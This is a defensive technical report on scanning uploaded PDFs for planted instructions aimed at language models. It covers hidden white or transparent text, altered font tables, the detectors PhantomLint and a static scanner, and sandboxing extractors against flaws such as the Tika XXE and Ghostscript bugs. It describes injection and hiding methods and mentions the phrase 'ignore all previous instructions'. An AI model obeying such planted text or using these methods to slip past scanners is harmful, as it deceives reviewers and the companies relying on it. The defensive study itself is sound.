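The simplest way to meet the coverage condition is to give the model only the scanned string. The application sends it as ordinary text, so the vendor has no file to open. OpenAI's documentation describes this method for files that one of its older interfaces doesn't accept. Sending only text also costs less. Anthropic estimates that on Bedrock, a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens as text and about 7,000 with the page images included.

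The developer has to give the model exactly the string that the scanner approved. If the application later cleans up the text or joins split words, it may create an instruction that wasn't there during the scan. The model also mustn't have a tool that can open the original file.

The main drawback of giving the model only extracted text is that it loses information that isn't in the words. In *GDP.pdf*, Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the kinds of PDF that people use at work, including leases, datasheets and construction plans. They argue that earlier tests measured OCR, layout, charts and tables separately, and that a high score on any one of these doesn't show whether a model can answer a realistic question. A model that gets only the extracted text loses the charts completely and may lose the layout of the tables.

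If the model reads only the extracted text of the supplier contract, how much the missing content matters depends on the question. The clause that lets the supplier raise its prices every January is a normal sentence, so a model can summarise it from plain text. A price table is riskier because the extractor may separate the products from their prices. A technical drawing in an appendix would disappear.

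A PDF's text layer can also be wrong when no one has tampered with the document. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compared Gemini's transcription with text exported by Acrobat and found errors in the PDF's own text layer, which a second extraction tool confirmed. The researchers had to use the printed page as their reference, and they conclude that reading the image can give a more faithful result. If an application passes on only the extracted text, the scanner and the model would both receive those errors, just as they would both receive a false price that an attacker had planted.

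Some of these losses are avoidable. An extractor that recognises tables can write each row as a line of text with its column headings, and the application can scan that version before passing it to the model. This helps with prices and delivery dates but not with drawings.

A company could give the model the scanned string by default and allow page images only for tasks that need them. For most questions about a contract's terms, the model would then read only what was scanned, and no images would need scanning. When a task does need images, the company would have to scan those too, at the size the model receives, or accept that the scan covers only part of what the model reads.

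## Can extracted text be checked against the rendered page?

Extracted text can be checked against the rendered page if the original file is available, and the check catches many differences that a text scanner cannot detect. Software can render each page as an image, read the image with OCR and compare the result with the extracted text. A much faster method searches the file for features that could make the two differ, though it also flags a lot of harmless documents. Software can also ignore the text layer and read only the image. None of these methods can identify visible text as an instruction to the model, so the application still needs a text scanner.

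### How the checks work

Take the supplier contract with the white sentence below the signature line. A comparison has four steps:

1. The extractor returns the text layer, along with the position of each passage on the page.
2. A renderer draws the page as an image.
3. OCR software reads the image.
4. A program lists the words that appear in the extracted text but not in the OCR text.

OCR finds only blank space where the white sentence is, so the program lists the whole sentence. It would do the same if the supplier had made the text transparent or covered it with a picture, because the comparison doesn't depend on the hiding method.

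Structural inspection checks a file's drawing commands and fonts against a rule for each known trick, such as text in the background colour or a passage with substitute text attached. It is quick and needs no image of the page, but it finds only the tricks it has rules for. A match shows that the page and the extracted text could differ, but not that they do.

A pipeline that reads only the rendered page uses steps 2 and 3, then discards the text layer. The scanner and the model both work from the OCR text, so there is nothing to compare.

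| Content of the contract | Compare with OCR | Inspect the structure | Read only the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| White sentence | Flagged | Flagged | Never reaches the model |
| False price in the extracted text | Flagged if the check covers ordinary text | Flagged if a rule covers the method | The model gets the price on the page |
| Instruction inside the logo | Missed, unless the check also looks for words found only in the image | Missed | The text scanner can check it |
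| Instruction in ordinary black type | Left to the text scanner | Left to the text scanner | Left to the text scanner |

In *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) rates a rule-based checker as cheap and fast, and rendering with OCR as very costly and very slow. Between them he places a method that renders the page without OCR and removes any content that doesn't affect the image. This method can't misread a word, but it would also remove the invisible text that OCR software adds to scanned pages to make them searchable. It also wouldn't catch a false price created with an altered character table, because the digits are drawn on the page and removing them would change the image. Wermelinger works for a company that makes PDF software and gives no measurements to support his ratings, but the timings in two research papers broadly agree with them.

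### PhantomLint

Murray (2025) built and tested PhantomLint, a comparison tool for PDF and HTML files. It first divides the document into blocks of text, each roughly a paragraph. A small language model then compares each block with a list of ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review. The model matches by meaning, so the wording doesn't have to be identical.

PhantomLint runs OCR only on blocks that contain a suspicious passage. It crops the page image to the block, reads the crop and lists the words in the block that OCR didn't find. If those words overlap with the suspicious passage, the tool reports a hidden prompt. A larger crop could include a visible copy of the same phrase, which would make the hidden one look visible too. Murray's own paper would cause this problem because it visibly quotes many prompts.

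PhantomLint enlarges the page area before extraction so that its extractor also returns text beyond the edge of the page. It also lets the extractor read switched-off layers. Any comparison tool needs steps like these, because it can't check text that its own extractor leaves out. For instance, if the extractor ignores substitute text, the comparison finds no difference, even though a vendor's software might give that text to the model.

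Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents:

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files with hidden prompts | 26 | All detected |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference | 3,257 | 3 false alarms |
| Real documents with hidden prompts | 113 | All detected |
| Real documents with visible prompts | 6 | None flagged |

The false-positive rate on the conference papers was 0.092%. OCR errors caused all three false alarms. Two involved non-English letters and the third a long passage in deliberately tiny type. A company that receives contracts in several languages could therefore see more false alarms than a conference whose papers are in English.

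The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because the sample favours prompts that PhantomLint was likely to recognise. Murray started with preprints already known to contain hidden prompts and found most of the other documents by searching Google for stock phrases. Some of those phrases, including the command to ignore all previous instructions, are on PhantomLint's list. The evaluation also counted a success if PhantomLint flagged any part of the hidden prompt.

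The conference papers could have been a fairer test. Murray chose them because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found no real ones. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them. Murray doesn't report a manual search of the papers it passed.

PhantomLint can't determine why someone hid a prompt. One preprint contained a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to include a particular phrase, so that the authors could detect a review written by a model. A thesis contained a hidden line instructing the model to replace every word of the text with "cheater". A person has to decide whether a hidden prompt is an attempt at fraud, a trap for careless reviewers or a joke.

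### Comparing every word

PhantomLint's phrase list reduces false alarms, but it also gives the tool a text scanner's main weakness. If the supplier words the white sentence like another contract term, the tool may never run OCR on it. The tool would also miss most hidden keywords in résumés, and Zhang and colleagues found these far more often than hidden instructions in the résumés they studied.

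A tool could compare every block instead, but OCR errors would then produce false mismatches. If the OCR software misreads one word in 200, a ten-page contract with 500 words per page would produce about 25 mismatches, and a false price might add only one more. The operator could flag only runs of several mismatched words, which would still catch the white sentence but miss the false price.

PhantomLint's comparison also ignores word order, so it wouldn't detect a swap of the contractor and the client in an indemnity clause during extraction. Liu and Ming warn of a similar problem with a font that makes the visible "ABC" extract as "CAB". A check that compares whole words would detect this, although they consider it undetectable by any comparison of the two texts because both contain the same letters. But a check that compares order would also have to handle tables and columns, where extraction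 and OCR can easily produce different orders even if nobody has tampered with the document.

PhantomLint looks only for words in the text layer that are missing from the page, so it would miss the instruction in the supplier's logo, which is on the page but not in the text layer. A tool that looked for such words would flag nearly every logo, stamp and signature that contains text, so it would be better to send the words to the text scanner than to treat them as suspicious.

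### A static scanner for PDFs

Liu and Ming built a structural checker, which they call a static scanner, to accompany their catalogue of extraction gaps. It searches the PDF's objects, drawing commands, layers and font data for the constructions that cause the four families of gaps. It ignores wording, so rephrasing an instruction doesn't help an attacker evade it.

The rules flagged all 25 of Liu and Ming's own test files. This shows that the rules work as intended, but it doesn't independently measure recall, because each rule was written for the gap in its test file. The scanner also flagged five of the seven samples they tried from an open-source attack toolkit. The other two hid text in the file's metadata and in zero-width characters, which the scanner wasn't designed to cover.

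They measured false alarms on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. A finding counts as high-confidence if the construction directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap. The table shows the share of documents with at least one finding:

| Family | High-confidence, web | High-confidence, academic | Any finding, web | Any finding, academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% | 0.24% | 6.81% |
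| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.28% | 0.04% | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | none | none | 1.53% | 3.08% |

The font rules caused most of the problems, producing high-confidence findings in 6.81% of the academic papers, or about 322. Liu and Ming inspected a random sample of 30 and found them all harmless. Most came from TeX, a typesetting system popular with scientists, which often embeds fonts without the table that converts character codes into letters. A few of the other 292 or so papers could still contain attacks, but the sample shows that a font finding alone is a poor reason to block a document.

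The rules for hidden text and semantic overrides are more useful because they seldom flagged documents in either collection. A company could reasonably send every document they flag to an employee. If it received 10,000 files a day like those from the web, the employee would get at most 94 of them.

Exempting TeX documents from the font rules would let an attacker avoid those rules by writing the contract in TeX. Software that detects TeX files can also make mistakes. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) found that an author could completely bypass arXiv's detection method, which relies on metadata and fonts, without changing the page's appearance.

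The conference reviewers who accepted Liu and Ming's paper raised the broader concern that the scanner's rules are rigid, so an operator can't adjust a threshold to trade recall against false alarms. A document may also contain one of the constructions and still be safe to give to a model.

### The daily workload

On the academic papers, the static scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per PDF on average. Rendering the papers with Poppler and reading them with Tesseract, a free OCR program, took more than 20 seconds each on the same hardware. For a company that receives 10,000 similar files a day, the processing time would be:

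- static scanner: 10,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes
- rendering and OCR: 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

Three machines could do 56 hours of work in a day, so many companies could afford to render every file. The delay may matter more when a buyer is waiting for a summary of a contract they just uploaded. But a one-page contract is far shorter than an academic paper, so it should take much less than 20 seconds.

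PhantomLint was slower, even though it runs OCR on only part of each document. It took an average of 43.75 seconds on the 119 real documents, many of them one- or two-page CVs, and 68.25 seconds on the conference papers. At 43.75 seconds each, 10,000 documents would take about 122 hours. Murray ran this prototype on a 2021 laptop, so a commercial version could probably be much faster.

Liu and Ming recommend using the static scanner to decide which files need a closer look. If a company's files resembled the web collection, the scanner would flag at most 271 of every 10,000, and rendering those would take about an hour and a half. If they resembled the academic papers, it would flag up to about 1,000, which would take under six hours. The company would avoid most of the OCR, but it would lose the main advantage of comparing extracted text with the rendered page, which is catching hiding methods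 that nobody has written a rule for.

### Filters that remove hidden text

Some extractors try to remove hidden text instead of reporting it. OpenDataLoader, an open-source PDF extractor, lists filters for hidden text, text beyond the edge of the page, tiny text and switched-off layers. These filters are on by default.

In Liu and Ming's tests with the default settings, the filters closed only three of the 11 hidden-text gaps. They removed text of almost zero size, text squashed to zero height and text in a switched-off layer. White text, transparent text and text under a picture got through, as did text beyond the edge of the page, despite the filter for it. OpenDataLoader also returned the wrong reading order in both column tests, although it advertises correct order for pages with several columns.

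By default, OpenDataLoader also leaves out headers, footers and images, which can contain text that a person can see. A scanner that relied on those defaults would miss an instruction in a PDF's footer, just as a scanner that relied on python-docx would miss one in the footer of a Word file.

Kimi's service also filters hidden text during its own extraction, but it is better at catching whole paragraphs than a few characters on a visible line. Seven of the 11 hidden-text gaps still worked in at least one of these forms, as did all three semantic overrides. A filter that removes whole paragraphs is a weak defence for contracts, because a few characters can change a price.

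According to *Upload File*, the documentation from Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, Kimi returns the extracted text to the application, which then puts it into the message for the model. This is useful for an extract-then-scan system because the application can scan exactly the text that the model will read, including anything the filter missed.

### Reading only the rendered page

An application can avoid the problems caused by hidden text and false character tables by never reading them. For security-sensitive documents, Luo and colleagues recommend rendering the page and interpreting the image with computer vision. When they used altered fonts to attack six platforms, most of the systems that relied on PDF text extraction returned the wrong text, while those that relied on OCR were robust.

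The method also works when a file stores visible letters out of order. Wermelinger gives the example of a CV that displays an ordinary sentence about the applicant's experience. An extractor that follows the stored order instead returns an instruction to recommend the applicant, followed by a few leftover words. OCR reads the sentence as it appears. An extractor that sorts letters by their position on the page would also get it right, with much less computation, but it wouldn't fix a false character table.

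A developer has to check that a tool discards the text layer. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* (2026) tested ten parsers on a single PDF. Only LLMWhisperer, in its form mode, kept out every kind of invisible text and look-alike character in the file. OneOffTech suspects that the cloud parsers that did well convert the page to an image and run their own OCR. But LiteParse returned white and transparent text even with OCR switched on. Many tools use OCR to add words from pictures but still read the text layer, so the hidden text is not removed. A vendor may also read images for short files and text for long ones, as Gemini's web chat appeared to do at 120 pages.

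OCR makes errors of its own. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that fonts, colours, resolution and scanning marks can all change what it returns, and the supplier controls most of these. Nguyen, Tran and Huynh, in *Legibility vs. Extractability*, study fonts designed to disrupt OCR while remaining readable to people. They want to stop students from copying restricted material out of screenshots, but a supplier could use such a font to hide an instruction to the model from the scanner. The instruction would probably fail if the model received only the garbled OCR text, but a model given the page image might read it. Giving the model the same OCR text that was scanned is therefore safer than giving it the image.

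The rendered page can also contain text that people can't see. Murray found that Tesseract could read letters only a shade away from the white background. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, so that the software misses what a person would miss. An application that reads only the rendered page would need a similar step. Otherwise a supplier could make the white sentence slightly grey, and it would reach the model while the buyer still saw blank space, though the text scanner might still catch it.

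Discarding the text layer also loses useful information. OneOffTech used the outlines and tags in long PDFs to find relevant sections for a client, which made the work about 50% faster and cut token use by roughly 70%. Some electronic invoices contain an attached data file with the exact amounts, so reading those amounts from an image adds a needless risk of error. Outlines, tags and attachments are as untrusted as the rest of the file, so an application that uses them has to scan them too.

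For ordinary contracts, the security benefit probably outweighs these losses, because most of the important terms are printed sentences and numbers. An application could use OCR text for the main document and the text layer only for passages where OCR confidence is low, as long as a person checks any price or date that differs between the two.

### Visible instructions

PhantomLint did not flag any of the six documents with visible prompts, as Murray intended. A paper about prompt injection should be able to quote an attack without being flagged, and he assumes that a person reading the document can see the prompt and judge it. But many companies use AI to process documents because nobody has time to read them all. There, a visible instruction deep in an appendix may be as effective as a hidden one.

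A text scanner alone would treat both instructions the same way. If the application also compares the extracted text with the rendered page, it can give more weight to the hidden instruction. Hiding an instruction is strong evidence of bad intent, so the application can block the contract. The visible instruction may be a quotation or an honest clause about the use of AI, so an employee should review it before the application blocks anything.

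### Where the check has to run

A scanning core that receives only extracted text can't run any of these checks, because the extractor returns the contract as a string, without the page image, fonts or positions. Rendering, OCR and structural inspection have to happen next to the extractor, in the same kind of sandbox, because they open the same hostile file.

The core can still avoid parsing files. The extractor could return two strings, one from the text layer and one from OCR, for the core to compare. The extractor could also return a short list of structural findings, such as "hidden text on page 1". Both options need an interface that carries more than a single string, and both depend on the extractor's output being accurate.

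Parsewall compares OCR with embedded text in its isolated worker, but it can't make this comparison when the application it connects to provides only text. Its plugin for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, can block Codex from opening a raw document on the user's computer. But when a user submits a message, Codex gives the plugin only the message text, without a list of attachments, so the plugin can't intercept a PDF attached directly to the message. According to Parsewall's documentation, users should run the scan as a separate step before Codex reads the file.

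## What can a hostile file do to the extractor, and how can it be contained?

A hostile file can make an extractor read private files, contact internal systems, run an attacker's commands or crash. The scanning core can't prevent any of this, because the extractor parses the file before the core receives any text. Operators can limit the damage by running the extractor in a sandbox that contains only the file being processed, but an attacker who takes over the extractor still controls the text it outputs.

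### Reading private files and internal addresses

Apache Tika is a Java library that extracts text from many file types. Versions 1.13 to 3.2.1 had a flaw that let an attacker use a PDF to make Tika read other files of the attacker's choice.

The flaw involved XFA, a type of form that a PDF can contain. XFA forms use XML, a markup language that lets an author refer to content stored elsewhere. When an XML parser reaches such a reference, called an external entity, it can fetch the content and insert it into the document. This is useful for splitting a long manual across several files, but dangerous when a stranger wrote the document and the parser runs on a company's server.

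SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-54988* describes the order of events. In the purchasing department's pipeline, the attack would work like this:

1. The supplier adds an XFA form to the contract, with a reference to an address that the supplier chose.
2. Tika opens the contract, finds the form and passes it to an XML parser.
3. The parser follows the reference from inside the company's network. The address may be that of a file on the server or of an internal system that outsiders can't reach.
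4. The parser treats the fetched content as part of the form.

The supplier still has to retrieve the content. If Tika includes it in the extracted text, the supplier could learn it from any summary or reply based on that text. A scanner that looks for instructions isn't designed to flag a list of passwords. The request alone can also do harm if the internal system acts on it.

Allison (2025), in *CVE-2025-54988*, announced the flaw in August 2025, rated it critical and told users to upgrade to version 3.2.2. The notice named Tika's PDF module, where the hostile form entered, as the affected component, but the flaw and its fix were both in a separate package, tika-core. A team that upgraded the PDF module but not tika-core was still exposed, and could have believed it had fixed the problem until Allison (2025), in *CVE-2025-66516*, corrected the notice in December, three and a half months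 later.

The first notice had also omitted that Tika's 1.x releases keep the PDF parser in a package with a different name, so a team that searched its servers for the PDF module wouldn't have found those copies. At least five other Tika packages include the module, so many users had it without choosing it.

The attack worked because Tika's parser followed a reference to outside content, as XML allows. Java's protection against memory errors didn't help, because the parser made none. NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, classes it as a failure to restrict such references. An extractor rarely needs outside content to read a contract, so it can usually refuse to fetch any.

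### Running commands through Ghostscript

Ghostscript is a free program that converts PDF and PostScript files into images and other formats. In July 2026, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found a flaw in it that let an uploaded file run commands on the server. iTnews reports that he had help from AI. He called the flaw Upload2Shell, and it is catalogued as CVE-2026-125396.

PostScript is a programming language for describing pages, so Ghostscript runs a PostScript file as a program. Ghostscript's -dSAFER mode is meant to stop that program from opening files or running commands. According to pwn.ai's own account, *Upload2Shell* (2026), Ghostscript's font loader could keep using memory after releasing it. A crafted file could use this error to change Ghostscript's memory, switch off -dSAFER, and run commands with the same access as the program processing the file.

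The protective mode failed because it was part of the program under attack. A sandbox has to restrict the extractor from outside, so that an attacker who exploits a memory error in the extractor can't turn the restrictions off.

An ordinary PDF can't carry the PostScript code that the attack needs, so the attacker gives a PostScript file a name ending in .pdf, .png or .jpg. The application accepts the name and passes the file to an image library, perhaps to make a thumbnail. Libraries such as ImageMagick and Pillow identify a file by its contents, so they recognise the PostScript and pass it to Ghostscript. Ferris (2026) points out in *Ghostscript sandbox escape reaches apps via file uploads* that the application itself may never call Ghostscript. Its developers may not know the program is on their server.

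The firm confirmed the attack on ten products. One was Mayan EDMS, a document management system, which ran the command after importing an attachment from an outside email through a document inbox. A purchasing department that collects contracts by email could have a similar setup. Roundcube, a webmail program, ran the command in all five trials when the recipient only viewed the message. But several attacks depended on optional settings. Roundcube needed a particular ImageMagick configuration, and the two wikis tested had to accept anonymous uploads.

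In many tests, the command ran as www-data, the account that web servers normally use on Debian. A web application often runs under the same account, so the attacker may be able to read its uploaded files and database password. Ferris calls the accounts low-privilege, which is true of their access to the rest of the machine.

Nobody has reported a real attack with Upload2Shell. iTnews reproduced the flaw on an older version of Ghostscript and found that version 10.08.0, which the software's maintainer, Artifex, had released on 8 September, was not affected. Debian's first security update for its stable version followed on 25 September and Ubuntu's on 21 October, but the flaw had no catalogue number until 9 November. A company that waited for a catalogue entry before updating would have left its extractor exposed for two months after the fix.

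Similar flaws have appeared in Ghostscript before. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2018-023* (2018) warned of several ways around -dSAFER. That year Artifex also fixed a related error, found by Tavis Ormandy, in the same font-handling file. Ken Sharp of Artifex calls the internal operation behind the latest flaw "well known to be a vulnerability, but difficult to eradicate", so the 2026 fix may not be the last.

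A second Ghostscript flaw from 2026 works with a genuine PDF. SC Media's *Critical Ghostscript vulnerability allows remote code execution* describes how a JPEG 2000 image inside the PDF could make Ghostscript write more data than the reserved memory could hold. The flaw is much harder to exploit than its severity score of 9.8 out of 10 suggests. Mynavi News' *PDFのアップロードでサーバ乗っ取りの恐れ、Ghostscriptに深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that researchers tried their attack 10,240 times against standard Linux packages and never got code to run. They succeeded only some of the time, and only on a server built for the test.

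An extractor that reads only the text layer doesn't need Ghostscript, but a pipeline that also renders pages for previews, OCR or comparison with the extracted text may use it. Rendering helps catch some deceptive contracts but also exposes another program to attack from hostile files.

### Loading and overwriting files

Pdfminer.six, a Python library for extracting PDF text, could run an attacker's code without any memory error. The library stores its character-decoding tables in pickle files, a Python format that can run code when loaded. This is safe as long as the library loads only its own tables, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-64512* (2025) explains that a PDF could direct it to a pickle file in another folder.

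The attacker therefore needs a second file somewhere the extractor can read. An application that keeps everyone's uploads in one shared folder makes this easier. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64512* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 8.6 and lists a fix in the version dated 7 November 2025. A separate advisory, CIRCL's *ghsa-f83h-ghpp-7wcc* (2025), casts doubt on whether that first patch was enough.

Unstructured, another Python library, had a flaw that let an attacker use an email file to write to the disk. An Outlook email saved as a .msg file can contain attachments, and the sender chooses their names. Corgea's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment* describes how a crafted name could make the library save an attachment outside the intended folder, which could overwrite data or replace a file that the server would later run as code.

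OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) rates this flaw 9.8 and lists version 0.18.18 as the first fixed version. The flaw affects only applications that use Unstructured to process attachments, so the risk is lower for a company that uploads contracts directly as PDFs.

Both libraries would pass Chromium's Rule of 2 even in a process with high privileges, because the rule counts Python as a safe language. Python prevents most memory errors, but it doesn't stop a library from using an untrusted file name without checking it.

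### Crashes and exhausted resources

A file can also stop the extractor from working. Ghostscript 10.05.0 fixed nine vulnerabilities, and heise's *Security patch* reports that such memory errors usually cause a crash but in many cases can also let malicious code in.

A file can use up memory without exploiting a bug. The compression method common in PDF and ZIP files can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold. Nous Research's file reader rejects documents over 50 MB, but a file just under that limit could in theory expand to nearly 50 GB. Other files use up processing time, for example with drawings so complicated that a renderer takes hours to finish a page.

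A crash can defeat the scan, because some applications let files through when the scanner is unavailable so that employees can keep working. A supplier could send one file to crash the extractor, then another with the planted instruction.

### Forging the extracted text

An attacker who can run code inside the extractor can make it return the contract's ordinary terms without the white sentence, so the scanner will find nothing wrong. If the application then gives the original PDF to a model, the model may read the sentence the extractor left out.

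Saved records won't reveal the forgery. Rerunning the scan on the saved string will give the same result, because the string itself is forged. Opening the original contract again with the same extractor doesn't help either, since the file can exploit it again. An auditor needs to extract the text with a different program, preferably one that shares no libraries with the first.

The damage can spread when one extractor process handles many files. Code from the supplier's contract could keep running and later raise the prices in the text extracted from a competitor's bid. The competitor's PDF would contain nothing malicious, and a scan of its extracted text would find no instruction. The attacker could also copy every later contract, including those unrelated to the supplier. The safest response to a suspected takeover is therefore to re-extract every file the process handled, not only the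 suspicious one.

### Checks before the extractor opens a file

A company can reject some hostile files before any complex parser opens them. The application should identify each file's type from its contents and accept only the types it needs. This would stop the disguised PostScript files used in Upload2Shell. Roundcube took this approach in October 2026, when it restricted the types of image attachment it passes to ImageMagick.

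WordPress had already closed its own upload path in August. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65640* (2026) reproduces the record, which gives that flaw a severity of 8.8 and lists fixes for every branch back to version 4.7. The fix didn't repair Ghostscript, so site owners also needed the Ghostscript update.

Type checks can't stop an attack that uses a genuine file of an accepted type. The Tika attack and the JPEG 2000 attack both arrive in real PDFs, and a company that buys from suppliers can't refuse PDFs. It can refuse PDFs with unusual features, such as XFA forms, but finding those features requires parsing the PDF.

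Limits on upload size, memory, processor time and output length protect against files that exhaust resources. The operating system or the sandbox has to enforce these limits, because an attacker may control the extractor. When a file exceeds a limit, the application should treat it as unscannable. The company should also limit how much each sender can submit, because even with a limit of 60 seconds per file, 1,000 hostile contracts could occupy a worker for nearly 17 hours.

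Updates remove known flaws, as long as they reach the copy the extractor uses. Ferris warns that updating a server's Ghostscript package doesn't update a separate copy inside a container image, a ready-made bundle of a program and the files it needs. The version number can also mislead, because Linux distributions often add a fix to an old version without changing its main number. According to Nous Research's documentation, its agent installs an optional converter for PDFs and older Office files the first time it needs one, if the settings allow it. A company could gain a new parser this way that its security team hasn't listed.

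### Isolating the extractor

Isolation is useful against flaws that nobody has found yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Each measure addresses a different part of the damage:

| Measure | Tika reads private data | Ghostscript runs commands | Unstructured overwrites files | A file exhausts memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type check by contents | No effect | Stops disguised PostScript | Helps only if the company refuses .msg files | No effect |
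| Limits on memory and time | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| New process and clean file system for each file | Hides other files | Protects later files | Discards the changes | Protects later files |
| No network or passwords | Blocks internal addresses | Limits what the commands can reach | No effect | No effect |
| Memory-safe parser | No effect | Prevents this kind of error | No effect | Little effect |

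Starting a new process for each file protects later uploads only if the old process ends and everything it wrote is deleted. If the extractor can write to a shared folder, a hostile file could leave a changed program there for the next process to run. A new process also takes time to start, and that delay is a larger share of the total processing time for a one-page contract than for a long manual.

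Cutting off the network stops the extractor from contacting internal systems or sending stolen data directly to the attacker, but data can still leave in the text the extractor returns. If the extractor can read a configuration file containing a password inside the sandbox, a hostile contract could make it include the password in the extracted text. The sandbox should therefore contain only the contract and the software needed to read it.

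Dangerzone, a tool that helps journalists open suspicious documents, is a well-documented example of strong isolation. Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot (2024) explain in *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* that its design assumes a determined attacker will find a flaw in the program that opens the document and take control of that program, so the developers concentrate on what the attacker can do next.

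Dangerzone originally relied on an ordinary Linux container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer but lets it make requests to the same kernel, the central part of the operating system. The developers had removed the container's network access and special permissions, but an attacker who found a flaw in the kernel might still have been able to escape and read the journalist's files.

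In version 0.7.0, the developers added gVisor, a program that Google released in 2018. It intercepts the requests that a contained program makes to the kernel and handles most of them itself, so an attacker now has to break out of gVisor before reaching the Linux kernel. gVisor is written in Go, a memory-safe language, which makes it less likely than the Linux kernel to have memory errors. Its main component can't open a file on the host or make a network connection, and a separate component checks each file request before carrying it out. The developers also made the container's file system read-only.

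Virtual machines are stronger still, and Métaireau and colleagues call them the gold standard. Dangerzone's developers tried them and found them too hard to maintain across different operating systems. A company that runs all its extractors on its own Linux servers wouldn't have that problem. gVisor slows down programs that read and write a lot of data. But Métaireau and colleagues say Google uses it to scan Gmail attachments for viruses, so it can evidently handle large volumes.

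Parsewall applies a similar approach to documents meant for a language model. Its worker has no network access and none of the special permissions that Linux can grant to a process. The worker can also start only a limited number of other processes, which stops a file from overloading the machine by making the worker copy itself repeatedly.

### When a file leaves its sandbox

A sandbox protects the company only if the parsing happens inside it. Hermes Agent, Nous Research's AI agent, can run its commands in a Docker container or on a remote machine. When the agent reads a document in that environment, its file reader transfers the bytes to the host and converts them there. Nous Research presents this as a convenience, because a document inside a sandbox then "reads the same as a local one".

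Suppose an employee doesn't trust a supplier's contract, so they put it in a container and ask an agent to read it. The agent's commands run inside the container, but the PDF converter opens the contract on the host. If the contract exploits a flaw in the converter, the attacker's code runs on the host, possibly with access to the agent's passwords and the employee's other files.

The documentation doesn't report any such attack, and the design is convenient because the developers maintain only one converter and the agent gets the same text wherever the file is. But the developers could keep much of this convenience by running the converter in its own sandbox and returning only the text. Any team that uses sandboxed agents should check where the parser runs, because the file's location doesn't determine that.

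### Returning pixels instead of a document

Even with a strong sandbox, the application has to accept output from a process that an attacker may control. If that output is supposed to be a cleaned PDF, a compromised extractor could return another hostile PDF, and the application would have to open it.

Dangerzone avoids this by returning pixels. Dangerzone's documentation describes three steps:

1. Inside the sandbox, the tool converts the document to a PDF if it isn't one already.
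2. Still inside, it turns each page into a list of red, green and blue values.
3. Outside the sandbox, it builds a new PDF from those values.

In a talk at FOSDEM (2025), a conference for open-source developers, the Dangerzone team stressed that the main application never opens the original document, because the document may be malicious. The application receives pixels from the sandbox instead of a PDF, because the sandbox may have been compromised.

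Pixels are easy to check. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch is about 1,240 by 1,754 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, it should take up about 6.5 MB, and the application can reject a page of any other length. Every possible byte is a valid brightness, so the application has no malformed values to misread.

The new PDF starts without a text layer, so Dangerzone can run OCR on the page images to make it searchable, as The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026) describes. An extract-then-scan system could scan that OCR text and give the same text to the model. If the model needs to see the pages, the application could send the rebuilt PDF, which no longer contains the supplier's fonts, forms or hidden layers. The vendor's software would then open a file that the company made. OCR programs are also large and complex, so they should run in a sandbox too, even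 though their input is much simpler.

### False or harmful text from a contained extractor

Conversion to pixels protects the application that receives the pages but doesn't guarantee that the pages are genuine. A compromised renderer could draw a contract with a different price or leave out the clause about increases every January. The rebuilt PDF would be safe to open but would misstate the agreement. For the same reason, a comparison between the page and the text layer is reliable only if the renderer and the extractor run in separate sandboxes. If they share one, an attacker who takes it over can make the two results match.

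Extracting the text with two different programs in separate sandboxes makes the output harder to forge, because a file would have to exploit both programs and make them produce the same false text. For a valuable contract, the buyer can also open the original in a disposable virtual machine and compare its prices and dates with the extracted text.

Extracted text can also be dangerous when nobody has attacked the extractor, because even a perfectly isolated extractor will return a planted instruction word for word.

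## What does labelling an upload as highly untrusted add?

Labelling an upload as highly untrusted lets the application decide how strictly to scan it and limit what the model may do after reading it, whatever the scan found. The limits are more valuable because they still work when the scanner misses an instruction. They can stop a planted sentence from making an assistant send a file to a stranger, but not from distorting a summary. They also make the assistant less useful with harmless documents.

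### How the source changes the meaning of an alarm

An alarm is more believable when the document comes from a source that often sends attacks. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged document really carries an injection:

P(injection | alarm) = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of documents from that source that carry an injection. The table applies the rule to 10,000 files from each of two sources, using the recall (99.8%) and false-positive rate (4.0%) of the main CrackedPDFs detector:

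| | Uploads from strangers | Trusted internal source |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 0.01% |
| Injected files | 100 | 1 |
| Correct alarms | about 100 | about 1 |
| False alarms | 396 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 20% | about 0.25% |

These figures are illustrative. The detector's error rates come from a synthetic test, and it would probably do worse on real contracts. The 1% is roughly the share of résumés that the hireEZ study flagged. Only about one résumé in 1,400 contained instructions, and at that rate fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. The 0.01% for internal documents is an assumption.

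Still, a company shouldn't use the same scanner settings for internal files and strangers' uploads. For alarms on internal files to be correct as often as those on strangers' files, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, a hundredth of its current value, which would probably reduce recall. The company could therefore review every flagged upload from a stranger but only the highest-scoring internal files. It could also reserve slow checks, such as comparing the extracted text with OCR output, for highly untrusted documents.

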